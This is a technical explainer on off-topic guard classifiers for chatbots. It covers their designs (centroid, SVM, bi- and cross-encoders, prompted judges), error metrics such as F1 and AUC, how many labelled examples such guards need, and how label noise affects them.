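# How training data limits the reliability of off-topic classifiers for chatbots

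## What an off-topic guard is and how it decides

An off-topic guard is a classifier that decides whether a user's message falls outside the scope a developer set for a chatbot. Most chatbots that companies and public agencies now put online run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can produce an answer on nearly any subject. The organisation usually wants answers on only one subject, so it puts a guard in front of the model. The guard checks each message first and either passes it to the model or blocks it and sends the user a stock reply about what the chatbot is for.

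Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, give the example of a healthcare-policy chatbot asked to write Python code. The code would be harmless, but writing it isn't the chatbot's purpose, and the operator pays for the computation. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built guards for a Japanese export-control chatbot partly to stop people from using its language model for free. Other off-topic requests carry legal risk, such as when a policy chatbot gives medical advice. Operators can't prevent off-topic requests, because most users don't know exactly what a given system can do, as Larson, Mahendran and colleagues pointed out in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019).

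### Two texts in, one verdict out

Chua and colleagues write the task as a function F(S, U). S is the description of the scope, often the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the language model. U is the user's message. F returns 1 if U is off-topic for S and 0 otherwise.

For the healthcare assistant, S might be "You answer questions about national healthcare policy" and U might be "Write a Python program that sorts a list of names". F should return 1. If S described a programming tutor instead, F should return 0 for the same message, because whether a message is off-topic depends on both S and U.

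Most guards compute a score p between 0 and 1, higher for messages that are more likely to be off-topic, and block the message when p exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the Python request scores 0.95 and "Is acupuncture a recognised treatment?" scores 0.45. With t at 0.5, the guard blocks only the Python request. Lowering t to 0.4 makes it block both, without any change to the classifier. Chua and colleagues report that thresholds in the Singapore government's deployments typically lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

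*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) defines the task in nearly the same way, for systems in which several specialised chatbots or agents share the work. Such a system can either refuse an off-topic message or send it to a different agent.

### Five designs, and where each gets its boundary

The designs that need less computation start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same point. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A model has to be trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) did this by tuning an existing language model on about a million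 sentence pairs, labelled for whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A guard with a few dozen examples of its own can therefore depend on a very large amount of labelled data that other people collected for other purposes.

The simplest guard measures distance to an average. The developer collects on-topic messages, embeds each one, and takes the mean of the embeddings, which gives a single point called the centroid:

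C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

When a new message arrives, the guard embeds it, computes its cosine similarity to C, and blocks the message if the similarity falls below a cutoff T. (Unlike the score p above, a high number here means on-topic.) Computing the centroid requires no off-topic examples, but Rzepka and colleagues used them to set the cutoff. They averaged the embeddings of 86 expert-written export-control questions, then chose the T that gave the highest accuracy on those 86 questions plus 86 off-topic ones. The on-topic examples therefore determine the centre of the allowed region, and both kinds together determine its size. A single average suits some scopes better than others. If the healthcare assistant covers both hospital subsidies and vaccination rules, the centroid falls between the two clusters and may not be very close to either.

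A linear classifier on embeddings uses both kinds of example from the start. It computes w·x + b, where x is the embedding of the message, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant, and classifies the message by the sign of the result. Rzepka and colleagues trained a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) on the same two sets of 86 messages. An SVM picks the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, so the boundary's position depends on the examples nearest to it. Examples deep inside either group could shift within that group without moving the boundary.

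The SVM and the centroid guard both treat a round cap on a sphere as on-topic. Rzepka and colleagues scaled the SVM's embeddings to length one, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere, and a flat boundary cuts a round cap off that sphere. A cosine cutoff also marks out a round cap, which contains every direction within a certain angle of the centroid. The two caps have different centres. The centroid guard's cap is centred on the average on-topic message, while the SVM's is centred on a weighted sum of on-topic examples minus a weighted sum of off-topic ones, so a different set of off-topic examples would tilt the boundary differently. The off-topic questions in the Japanese study came from a collection for testing whether language models refuse properly, and included "What kind of disorder is ADHD?"

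Neither design takes the scope description as an input, so the scope is implicit in the examples and each new chatbot needs a new set. The next two designs take S and U together, so one trained guard can serve many chatbots. Each training example is a triple of a scope, a message, and a label for whether the message is off-topic for that scope. The scopes have to vary, because if every triple came from the healthcare assistant, S would be constant and the classifier could label messages correctly without using it. Chua and colleagues used a language model to write triples for many scopes.

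A bi-encoder turns the scope and the message into embeddings separately, then compares the two. Chua and colleagues built theirs on a small embedding model with 33 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their version adds trainable layers on top of each embedding, condenses each side to a single vector, joins the two vectors, and feeds the result to a final layer that outputs the score. Some of the added layers let information pass between the two sides, so the model isn't a pure bi-encoder.

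A cross-encoder joins the scope and the message into one text and processes them in a single pass, so it can relate every word of the message to every word of the scope, such as "Python" to "healthcare policy". This is easier to learn than what a bi-encoder does. As *Augmented SBERT* (2020) explains, a bi-encoder has to map each text to a sensible point in vector space without access to the other one, and needs enough training examples to learn how. A guard compares each message with only one scope, so it mostly avoids the usual drawback of cross-encoders, which is the amount of computation they need to compare many texts. By Reimers and Gurevych's count, finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million passes with a cross-encoder and only 10,000 with a bi-encoder.

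In both designs, the boundary comes from the labelled triples and has no simple shape. Training adjusts the network until pairs with the off-topic label get high scores and the rest get low ones. The network's behaviour on a scope unlike any in the training set depends on how well it has learned relevance in general, rather than the particular subjects it trained on.

The fifth design has no training step of its own. The developer describes the scope in plain language and prompts a general language model to judge each message against it. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check of this kind. Its example is a customer-support chatbot for an online shop, which may discuss orders, deliveries, returns and products. The developer also names a model and sets a confidence threshold, 0.7 in the example. The check returns a flag for off-topic content and a confidence between 0 and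 1. In the documentation's sample output, a message has a confidence of 0.85, above the threshold, but isn't flagged. The number is evidently the model's confidence in its verdict, whether on-topic or off-topic, so it isn't quite the score p.

Here the boundary comes from the written scope and the language model's earlier training, and a developer can move it by rewording the scope. A developer can build such a guard without labelled examples, though OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* suggests putting a few in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on them, to raise accuracy. Labelled examples are necessary for checking whether the guard works. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes a file of test messages, each with the verdict the guard should reach.

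Some products combine the trained and prompted designs. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* is an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether messages are on topic. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) introduced the kind of training data it uses, in which on-topic conversations come with off-topic "distractors". The developer still describes the scope in words. The model's input also includes the conversation so far, which F(S, U) leaves out. This helps with a message like "And for children?", whose topic depends on the previous question.

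### Counting the errors

The positive class, the thing the guard is there to detect, is off-topic messages. Suppose the healthcare assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 200 are off-topic, and the guard does this with them:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 180 (true positives) | 20 (misses) | 200 |
| On-topic | 40 (false alarms) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

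Recall is the share of off-topic messages that the guard blocks (180 out of 200, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of on-topic messages that it blocks (40 out of 800, or 5%). Precision is the share of blocked messages that are off-topic (180 out of 220, or about 82%). Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that is off-topic (20% in this example).

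No single one of these numbers is safe to read alone. A guard that blocks everything has perfect recall. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common way to combine two of them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above, F1 is about 0.86. The guard that blocks everything would get 0.33 on the same messages. F1 doesn't count the 760 on-topic messages that were correctly let through, and some researchers prefer a measure that does. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic messages accepted and the share of off-topic messages refused. That gives 0.92 for the same table, so scores on the two measures can't be compared directly.

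Which error matters more depends on the chatbot. Larson and colleagues chose to report recall because a miss gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm only produces a message asking the user to try again. But someone who asks about a subsidy three times and gets the same stock reply each time may consider false alarms more serious than that.

All of these figures hold for one threshold, while AUC covers every threshold. It is the area under the curve formed by plotting recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. More usefully, it is also the chance that a random off-topic message scores higher than a random on-topic one. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof, which runs roughly as follows. Each time the threshold drops past the score of an on-topic message, the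 curve moves one step to the right and gains a thin vertical strip of area. The strip's height is the recall at that point, which is the share of off-topic messages that score higher than that on-topic message. The total area is the average of these heights over all the on-topic messages, which equals the share of all possible pairs in which the off-topic message scores higher.

If a guard scores three off-topic messages at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three on-topic ones at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are nine ways to pair an off-topic message with an on-topic one. The off-topic message scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves AUC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a guard with its threshold at 0.5 would then block nothing, so a high AUC doesn't show that the threshold is well placed.

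### Off-topic and harmful are different questions

A safety classifier decides whether a message or reply is harmful, whatever the chatbot's scope. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, scores each prompt against a fixed list of harms, and different applications may set different thresholds on the same scores. An off-topic guard can't work this way because changing the threshold doesn't change how requests are ranked. The Python request should rank near the top for off-topicness with the healthcare assistant, but near the bottom with the programming tutor.

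Whether a request is off-topic and whether it is harmful are separate questions. The Python request is off-topic but harmless, whereas a question about how to word a claim so that the insurer pays for a treatment the patient never had is harmful even though it is about healthcare policy. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a more awkward case, in which a user asks a chatbot in a clinical research platform to recommend a treatment. The chatbot is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation, so even a medically correct recommendation could breach regulations or professional norms.

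Lei and colleagues call the ability to stay within a set purpose "operational safety". They describe the requests a specialised assistant should accept as a subset of those that general safety rules permit. An off-topic guard therefore often catches harmful messages too, since a request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is also off-topic for a healthcare policy chatbot. Findings about safety classifiers apply only partly to off-topic guards, because a developer can collect harmful examples once and reuse them for many chatbots, while an off-topic example may no longer be off-topic when the scope changes.

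### Everything else is a large category

The developer of the healthcare assistant can list the on-topic subjects (subsidies, eligibility, insurance rules and so on) and collect example messages for each. Off-topic messages can be about anything else, including Python, football scores, wedding speeches, tax returns, and subjects that nobody on the development team has heard of. NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* instructs its topic judge to treat anything outside the domain of the assigned role as off-topic by default. Lei and colleagues note that nobody can test a chatbot on every off-topic subject, so they use a sample of exam questions from many subjects.

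Even collecting the sample is difficult. Larson and colleagues built a dataset around an assistant with 150 supported intents (things a user might want done, such as transferring money), and asked paid crowd workers for queries that the assistant would not support. Only about 69% of the queries they received were out of scope. Identifying the rest required people who knew all 150 intents well.

A classifier with two labels treats both classes alike, which causes problems in regions where it has no examples. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, call such regions "open space". A flat boundary assigns half of all space to the on-topic side, including places arbitrarily far from any on-topic example. A curved boundary sometimes fixes this. The most common support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary scores a message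 by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, plus a constant b. Far from every example, the similarities shrink to zero and only b is left. If b leans towards off-topic, the guard blocks everything in that remote region, as it should, but if b leans towards on-topic, the guard accepts an unlimited region where it has no examples. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that the sign of b determines which of these happens, and note that both signs occur in ordinary use, depending on the training data.

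Scaling embeddings to length one removes the infinite distances, but a milder form of the problem remains. If the off-topic training examples for the healthcare assistant are all about programming and sport, the SVM learns to separate healthcare policy from those subjects. It may well accept a question about pension law, which shares a good deal of vocabulary with healthcare policy.

A guard can draw a closed boundary around the on-topic examples and block everything outside it. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) gives each known intent its own centroid and radius, so the allowed region is a set of balls. Training uses only on-topic examples to set the radii, expanding a ball when an example of its intent falls outside it and shrinking the ball when one falls inside. Shaheen and Mendelson also use only on-topic examples, but they record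 which of a language model's internal features tend to follow one another from layer to layer as the model processes on-topic text. They then give a high score to any message whose sequence of features is unusual by comparison.

This approach assumes that any input unlike the on-topic examples is off-topic. Shaheen and Mendelson explicitly treat the task as out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting inputs unlike the training data. Such inputs are often off-topic, but not always. A question about subsidies written in teenage slang, or with half the words misspelled, can be very unlike the examples that a civil servant wrote and still be one the healthcare assistant is meant to answer.

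All of this assumes that the chatbot's scope has limits. Chua and colleagues give the extreme case of a system prompt that says "Chat about anything". Almost any message is then on-topic, so a guard has very little to detect.

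## How many labelled examples a guard needs

By a standard formula from statistical learning theory, a typical off-topic guard needs about 300,000 labelled examples, yet developers have trained useful topic classifiers on a few hundred. Pretraining accounts for most of the difference, because a pretrained model can separate many topics before anyone labels a message for the guard.

### The worst-case bound

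A classifier's error rate on a sample of messages differs from its true error rate by chance. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points with 100 messages and about 1.5 with 400. The number of examples needed grows with one over the square of the sampling error the developer will tolerate, so halving that error takes four times as many.

Training adds a second problem because it searches many possible classifiers for one that does well on the sample. The more candidates there are, the more likely a poor one is to do well by luck. Learning theory measures the range of candidates with the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, it equals the number of values in the embedding plus one for the constant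 b.

The two effects combine into the usual bound:

n ≈ C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. The tolerance ε is how far the trained classifier's error may exceed that of the best classifier of the same type. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant that differs from proof to proof.

Many embedding models produce 768 numbers, so d is 769 for a linear guard. With a tolerance of 5%, 1/ε² is 400. If C is 1 and we leave out the δ term, which is only about 3 for a 5% chance of failure, n is 769 × 400, or roughly 300,000. If some linear boundary makes no errors, the requirement grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so n is 769 / 0.05, or about 15,000, times a logarithmic factor.

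The bound is this high because it holds for any messages and any labels. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can fit almost any set of 769 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Rzepka and colleagues trained their export-control guard on 172 messages. With embeddings of that size, a perfect score on those messages would not by itself show that the guard works on new ones.

### Why practice needs far fewer

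In practice, an embedding model has already learned from other text to place "subsidy" near "co-payment" and far from "Python". The healthcare assistant's on-topic messages therefore start out close together, and the guard only has to draw a boundary around them.

If every embedding has length one and some flat boundary leaves every message at least a distance γ away on the correct side, 1/γ² replaces the dimension in the bound. The expected error of a support vector machine trained on n examples is then at most about 1/(γ²n). If γ is 0.2, then 1/γ² is 25, and an error of 5% takes 25 / 0.05, or 500 examples, compared with 300,000 when the bound uses the embedding's 768 dimensions. Few real collections of messages have a perfectly clean gap, so this is only a guide to the scale.

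A better embedding model can therefore replace a great many labels. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the same small safety classifier for Singapore on top of six embedding models. On a benchmark in Singlish, the local mix of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, F1 ranged from 0.446 with the worst embedding model to 0.881 with the best.

### Learning curves

The bound also works in reverse. For a fixed type of classifier, it implies that the excess error shrinks like 1/√n, so each doubling of the examples multiplies it by about 0.71. Real classifiers often follow a curve of the same general shape:

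error = a·n^(−b) + c

The constant a sets the height of the curve, b sets how fast it falls, and c is the level it will not fall below, however many examples are added. The developer has to estimate all three.

Suppose the healthcare assistant's guard has an error of 14% with 100 training examples, 10% with 200 and 7.3% with 400, and that the floor is 2%. Subtracting the floor leaves an excess of 12, 8 and 5.3 points. Each doubling of the examples leaves about two thirds of the excess, so b is log₂(1.5), or about 0.585. To reach a total error of 3%, the excess must fall to 1 point, a twelfth of its value at 100 examples. That takes ln 12 / ln 1.5, or about 6.1 doublings, so the guard needs 100 × 2^6.1, or about 7,000 examples.

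| Examples | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| 400 | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| 1,600 | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 6,400 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 25,600 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The first 1,500 additional labels remove almost ten points of error. The last 19,200 remove about half a point.

Forecasts like this are fragile because nobody knows the floor in advance. If the developer fits all three constants to the three measurements, and the third measurement is 7.5% instead of 7.3%, the estimated floor rises to 3.3% and an error of 3% becomes unreachable. If it is 7.1%, the estimated floor disappears and about 2,300 examples are enough to reach 3%. A test set of 1,000 messages is too small to distinguish these cases, because chance typically moves an error of 7.3% by 0.8 points up or down. A curve fitted to three small training sets can probably predict the error after one or two more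 doublings of the training set, but not after six.

### What the floor consists of

Part of the error floor comes from disagreement about the right answer. If two sensible people would label a message differently, no classifier can match both. Mistakes in the test labels also raise the floor. Another part comes from information the classifier can't use. The embedding may have lost the detail that matters, a flat boundary may be too simple for the scope, or the message may make sense only with the previous question. The rest comes from missing coverage. If the source of the training examples contains no messages on some subject, collecting more from it won't help.

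The topic classifier in *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth, 2026) shows both disagreement and missing coverage. It decides whether a web search is geospatial, meaning that answering it requires geographic knowledge. For example, "countries bordering Ukraine" is geospatial, but "keep your distance" isn't. The queries came from a collection of 1.01 million real Bing searches.

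Ilyankou and colleagues trained it with SetFit, a method for learning from few labels. SetFit first adjusts an embedding model on pairs of labelled examples, moving their embeddings closer together if the labels match and further apart if they differ. It then fits a simple classifier to the adjusted embeddings. Two hundred examples make 19,900 possible pairs, so a small set of labels provides a lot of training material.

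The classifier was trained on 200 labelled queries, with 200 more used to choose when to stop training. On 800 other queries, it reached an F1 of 0.930, counting geospatial queries as the positive class. As an off-topic guard for a mapping chatbot, it would have produced 27 false alarms and 26 misses on those 800, with an F1 of about 0.94 for off-topic messages. Most of the 53 errors were arguable cases such as "biggest snakes in world".

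People also found these cases hard. All three authors labelled the same 200 queries and agreed on 179. They split two to one on the other 21, so any two authors disagreed on 7% of the queries on average. The classifier disagreed with the lead author's labels on 6.6% of its test queries, about as often as another author would, so more training labels could hardly have improved its score.

Ilyankou and colleagues retrained the classifier on all 1,200 of their labelled queries and ran it on the whole collection. The queries it accepted included a cluster of 1,045, largely about planets and space, which their definition excludes. They attributed this to a probable lack of such queries in the training data. These queries are so rare that a random sample of 1,200 would contain about one. Their rarity is also largely why the test of 800 queries did not reveal the problem.

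### Fewer than a hundred labels

With fewer than about 100 labelled examples, accuracy usually still rises quickly as more are added. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) used SetFit to sort requests to AI agents by intent. Going from 8 to 16 examples per class raised accuracy in most classes, with the largest gain for requests to set a schedule.

*Signals and Queries* (2026) tested whether adjusting the embedding model is worthwhile with so few labels. With 20 examples for each policy, SetFit found 90% of the relevant cases, but only 31% of what it flagged was correct. A plain linear classifier on the unadjusted embeddings did slightly better. According to *Signals and Queries*, how well the 20 examples covered the policy limited the results more than the classifier or the embedding model did. This fits the geospatial result, where SetFit had ten times as many examples and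 covered its subject well.

Some guards skip training and compare each message with stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a safety classifier that stores 50 harmful and 50 harmless texts. For each new text, the guard records a language model's internal activations at nine layers and computes a separate sentence embedding. In each of these representations, it finds the 13 nearest stored texts and takes a vote of their labels, giving closer texts more weight. It then combines the votes into a final score.

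On texts of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), this method reached an AUC of 0.810 with one language model and 0.746 with another. This means it ranks a harmful text and a harmless one in the wrong order for about one in every four or five such pairs. That is a reasonable start for 100 labels, but no threshold on this ranking will produce a guard that both misses few harmful texts and wrongly flags few harmless ones.

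The choice of the next 100 examples made a large difference. The stored texts were all short, and the average AUC on texts of more than 1,000 tokens was only 0.721. Ronchetti added a second set of 50 longer texts per class, used only for comparison with longer inputs, and the average AUC rose to 0.886. A hundred more short examples would probably have helped much less.

### From 500 examples to 5,000

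In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) measured how a safety classifier's performance changed with the number of training examples. They built the classifier on Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote a chain of reasoning for each training example, and the classifier learned to produce such reasoning followed by a verdict. For each training-set size, the researchers drew four random subsets and trained a separate model on each.

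| Training examples | Passes through the data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 5 | 0.841 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |

The first five rows with training suggest that a developer needs several thousand examples. With 500, the classifier was worse on average than the original model with no training for the task, and with 1,000 it was barely better. It improved between 1,000 and 5,000 examples, but not beyond that.

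Five passes through 500 examples give a model only a tenth as much training as five passes through 5,000, so the small subsets provided both fewer examples and less training. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on 500 examples for 50 passes (last row), which equals the amount of training in the 5,000-example runs. Its F1 was 0.828, against 0.840 for those runs, so ten times as many distinct examples added only about 0.012 when the amount of training was equal. The 50-pass figure comes from a single subset, so its exact value is uncertain, but a developer with few labels should try training for longer before paying for more.

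Most of the extra examples were also easy. A trained model judged each example in the training set four times and was right all four times on 85% of them. A second round of training with extra copies of the difficult ones raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848, a small gain but larger than the one from going from 5,000 examples to the full set.

These are safety results, but one experiment is close to off-topic detection. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their models on written policies that differed from the ones used in training, much as a guard may have to apply a new scope description. The original model's F1 was 0.788, compared with 0.864 after training on 500 examples and 0.878 after training on the full set.

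Adding a different kind of data helped more. Mixing in on-topic and off-topic conversations of the kind introduced in *CantTalkAboutThis* raised F1 on the new policies from 0.871 to 0.893. Training a guard to judge messages against many scopes seems to help it apply unfamiliar rules, which is encouraging for guards that take the scope as an input.

### LeanGuard and the value of 100,000 labels

The clearest evidence on larger training sets comes from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), which introduced a safety classifier called LeanGuard. LeanGuard is built on ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder turns text into numbers without writing any new text, and this one is bidirectional, so it interprets each word using the words on both sides.

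LeanGuard takes a user's request, with or without the chatbot's reply, and its encoder condenses this input into a single vector h. Three separate linear classifiers then use h to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies or refuses, and whether the reply is harmful. This all takes one pass through the network.

Each of the three classifiers has a penalty, the cross-entropy, that grows as it gives the correct label a lower probability. Training adjusts all the weights, including the encoder's, to reduce the sum of these penalties. The data are 127,465 labelled conversations that other researchers had assembled for GuardReasoner, a family of safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na used the verdicts and dropped the reasoning. Na ran the training three times with different random seeds, each time making one pass through the data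 in batches of 16 (about 8,000 updates), on texts of up to 1,024 tokens.

The evaluation covers 13 public test sets in three groups, one for each question. Na computed an F1 for each group, weighting the test sets by size, and averaged the three. LeanGuard scored 0.8143 when trained on about 32,000 labelled examples, a quarter of the full 127,465. Adding the remaining examples, roughly 95,000, raised the score by 0.0147 to 0.8290.

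Even this may overstate how much the labels helped. If the smaller run also made a single pass, it had a quarter of the updates as well as a quarter of the data, as with the small subsets in *Safety Through Reasoning*. Training for longer on the full data raised F1 to 0.8337, so LeanGuard hadn't learned all it could from its examples.

The curve is very flat at this point. Quadrupling the data reduced the shortfall from a perfect F1 by about 8%. If the shortfall has no floor and keeps falling at this rate, halving it would take more than 100,000 times as much data. A floor is the more natural explanation, because the 13 test sets come from different groups with their own ideas of harm, and no classifier can satisfy all of them. Na also corrupted some of the training labels on purpose, and F1 fell only slowly (see the next section).

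Na mainly tested whether labels that include reasoning train a better classifier than verdicts alone. On the same base model, Llama 3.2 with 1.24 billion parameters, F1 was 0.8135 when the classifier learned to write reasoning before its verdict and 0.8142 when it learned the verdict alone. Sreedhar and colleagues found a small advantage for reasoning on their larger model, 0.841 against 0.832 on the full training set. A developer who can collect only verdicts probably loses little if the rules are fixed.

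### A flat curve with a hidden starting point

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, also found no significant improvement from more training data. They trained on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples from the GuardReasoner data and concluded that 2,500 or 5,000 are enough for their method.

The method, however, starts with a guard that already writes out its reasoning, and replaces that reasoning with a fixed sequence of about 250 learned vectors so that the guard can answer faster. Training adjusts only those vectors, not the guard's own weights. The data-size experiment used GuardReasoner models, and Na notes that the released versions with one and three billion parameters had trained on this same collection of 127,465 examples. The "2,500-example" guards had therefore already learned from the whole collection. The experiment shows that 2,500 examples are enough to compress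 an existing guard's reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how many are needed to train a guard from scratch.

A more useful comparison in *PSRT* involves four other models, with eight or nine billion parameters each, that Zhao and colleagues trained on 8,000 queries. On five test sets that mixed harmful and harmless requests, their average F1 was 0.729. The three GuardReasoner models averaged 0.841, and even the smallest, with one billion parameters, reached 0.824. The training methods also differed, so the number of examples can't explain the whole gap. Variety probably mattered. Half of the 8,000 queries came from general-purpose collections, and Zhao and colleagues say the queries they had a language model rewrite to sound sensitive were too similar. Sreedhar and colleagues used only 5,000 examples, sampled at random from a broad collection, and got an F1 of 0.840 on partly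 overlapping test sets.

LionGuard 2 makes a similar case for data that match the guard's own users. Tan and colleagues trained the final version on 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 were comments from Singaporean forums and 3,776 came from public English datasets. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.803, compared with 0.453 for the public data alone and 0.815 for the two together. The public set was much smaller, so its origin isn't the only reason for its low score, but adding it to the local comments raised the average F1 by only 0.012.

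They also compared small classifiers on frozen embeddings with a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, to see whether about 31,000 labels justify fine-tuning a large model. On their own test set, the small classifiers scored 0.829 and Llama Guard 0.821. On the Singlish benchmark, Llama Guard scored 0.898 and the small classifiers 0.858. Llama Guard took 16 hours to train on a specialised processor, while the small classifiers took a minute on an ordinary one. For an organisation that has to retrain whenever a chatbot's scope changes, the faster training may well be worth the lower Singlish score.

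### Trained classifiers against written policies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models that reason from a written policy supplied by the developer, so they need no training labels. However, OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform these models, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

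OpenAI's other results help explain why complicated rules remain difficult. In an internal test, two models each received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%.

With a single policy, the models did well. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, the larger model had an F1 of 0.793 and the smaller 0.799. Both scored 0.829 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. In Na's tests, the smallest GuardReasoner model scored only 0.739 and 0.698 on these two datasets, despite its 127,465 training examples. It is a far smaller model, but it probably also scored lower because it had learned other groups' definitions of harm, whereas OpenAI wrote the policies for its own dataset. A classifier learns the rules that its annotators followed, and if those differ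 from the developer's rules, more labels of the same kind won't correct the mismatch.

The geospatial study allows a rough comparison between prompting a language model and training a topic classifier. Before labelling by hand, Ilyankou and colleagues had a Llama 3.1 model classify each query five times, using a prompt with a few examples. If one "geospatial" vote out of five is enough to count a query as geospatial, the model was wrong on 74 (6.2%) of the 1,200 queries that the lead author later checked. The classifier trained on 200 labels was wrong on 6.6% of its test queries. The lead author was correcting the language model's own labels, which may have made its error rate look lower. Even so, on a subject this easy to describe, a short prompt and 200 labels seem to have worked about equally well. The trained classifier was also small enough to label a million queries with little compute.

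OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the written-policy approach when developers lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk, or when rules change quickly. Most new chatbots are in that situation. The drawback is that reasoning about every message takes time and computation.

Another option is to train a small model on other people's labels and give it the developer's policy when it runs. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shieldstral* with a three-billion-parameter safety classifier. They pooled datasets with conflicting definitions of harm by turning each example into a yes-or-no question, and report that the classifier can match or outperform much larger models with fixed categories. An off-topic guard that takes the scope description as input may likewise need many thousands of labels, but none have to come from the chatbot it protects.

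### What each quantity of labels has bought

Hundreds of labelled examples have been enough to train a good classifier for a single, clearly defined topic. With 200, the geospatial classifier agreed with its lead author about as often as the other authors did. With 100 or fewer, results have depended heavily on which examples the developer chose.

Safety classifiers that cover many kinds of harm have reached most of their achievable accuracy with thousands of labelled examples. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, F1 levelled off at about 5,000 varied examples, and 500 came close with enough training passes. An off-topic guard meant to work for many chatbots faces a similarly broad task, so thousands is a sensible first estimate for it too, though the evidence comes from safety classifiers.

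Training on tens of thousands of labelled examples has produced small improvements on public benchmarks. LeanGuard's score, for example, rose by 0.0147 when its training set grew from 32,000 to 127,465 examples. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples have also outperformed models that work from a written policy. For one chatbot with a narrow scope, the cost of labelling that many examples would be hard to justify.

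## How wrong and inconsistent labels change a guard

An isolated wrong label does a guard little harm, but a pattern of them does a great deal. Suppose several people label messages for the healthcare assistant. One of them is tired and marks a request for a Python program as on-topic, a random slip that could have happened with any message. Another believes that dental care isn't part of healthcare policy and marks every question about dental subsidies as off-topic. This error is systematic and confined to one kind of message near the edge of the scope. The developer can also cause inconsistent labels. If the scope description doesn't make clear whether sick pay belongs to healthcare policy, two careful people may label the same question differently without either of them being wrong.

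Researchers call all of this label noise, but more data helps with only some of it.

### Random slips make each label worth less

Suppose every label has the same chance η of being flipped, whatever the message. A guard with a true error rate of e disagrees with a label either because the guard is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − η), or because the guard is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)η. Together these make

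apparent error = η + (1 − 2η)e

With 20% of labels flipped, a guard with a true error of 5% appears to be wrong on 23% of messages, and one with a true error of 10% appears to be wrong on 26%. Training still favours the better guard because its measured error is lower. But the gap between the two shrinks from 5 points to 3, a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of labels flipped.

The number of examples needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over the square of the gap's size. Randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels therefore multiplies the number needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no number of examples is enough.

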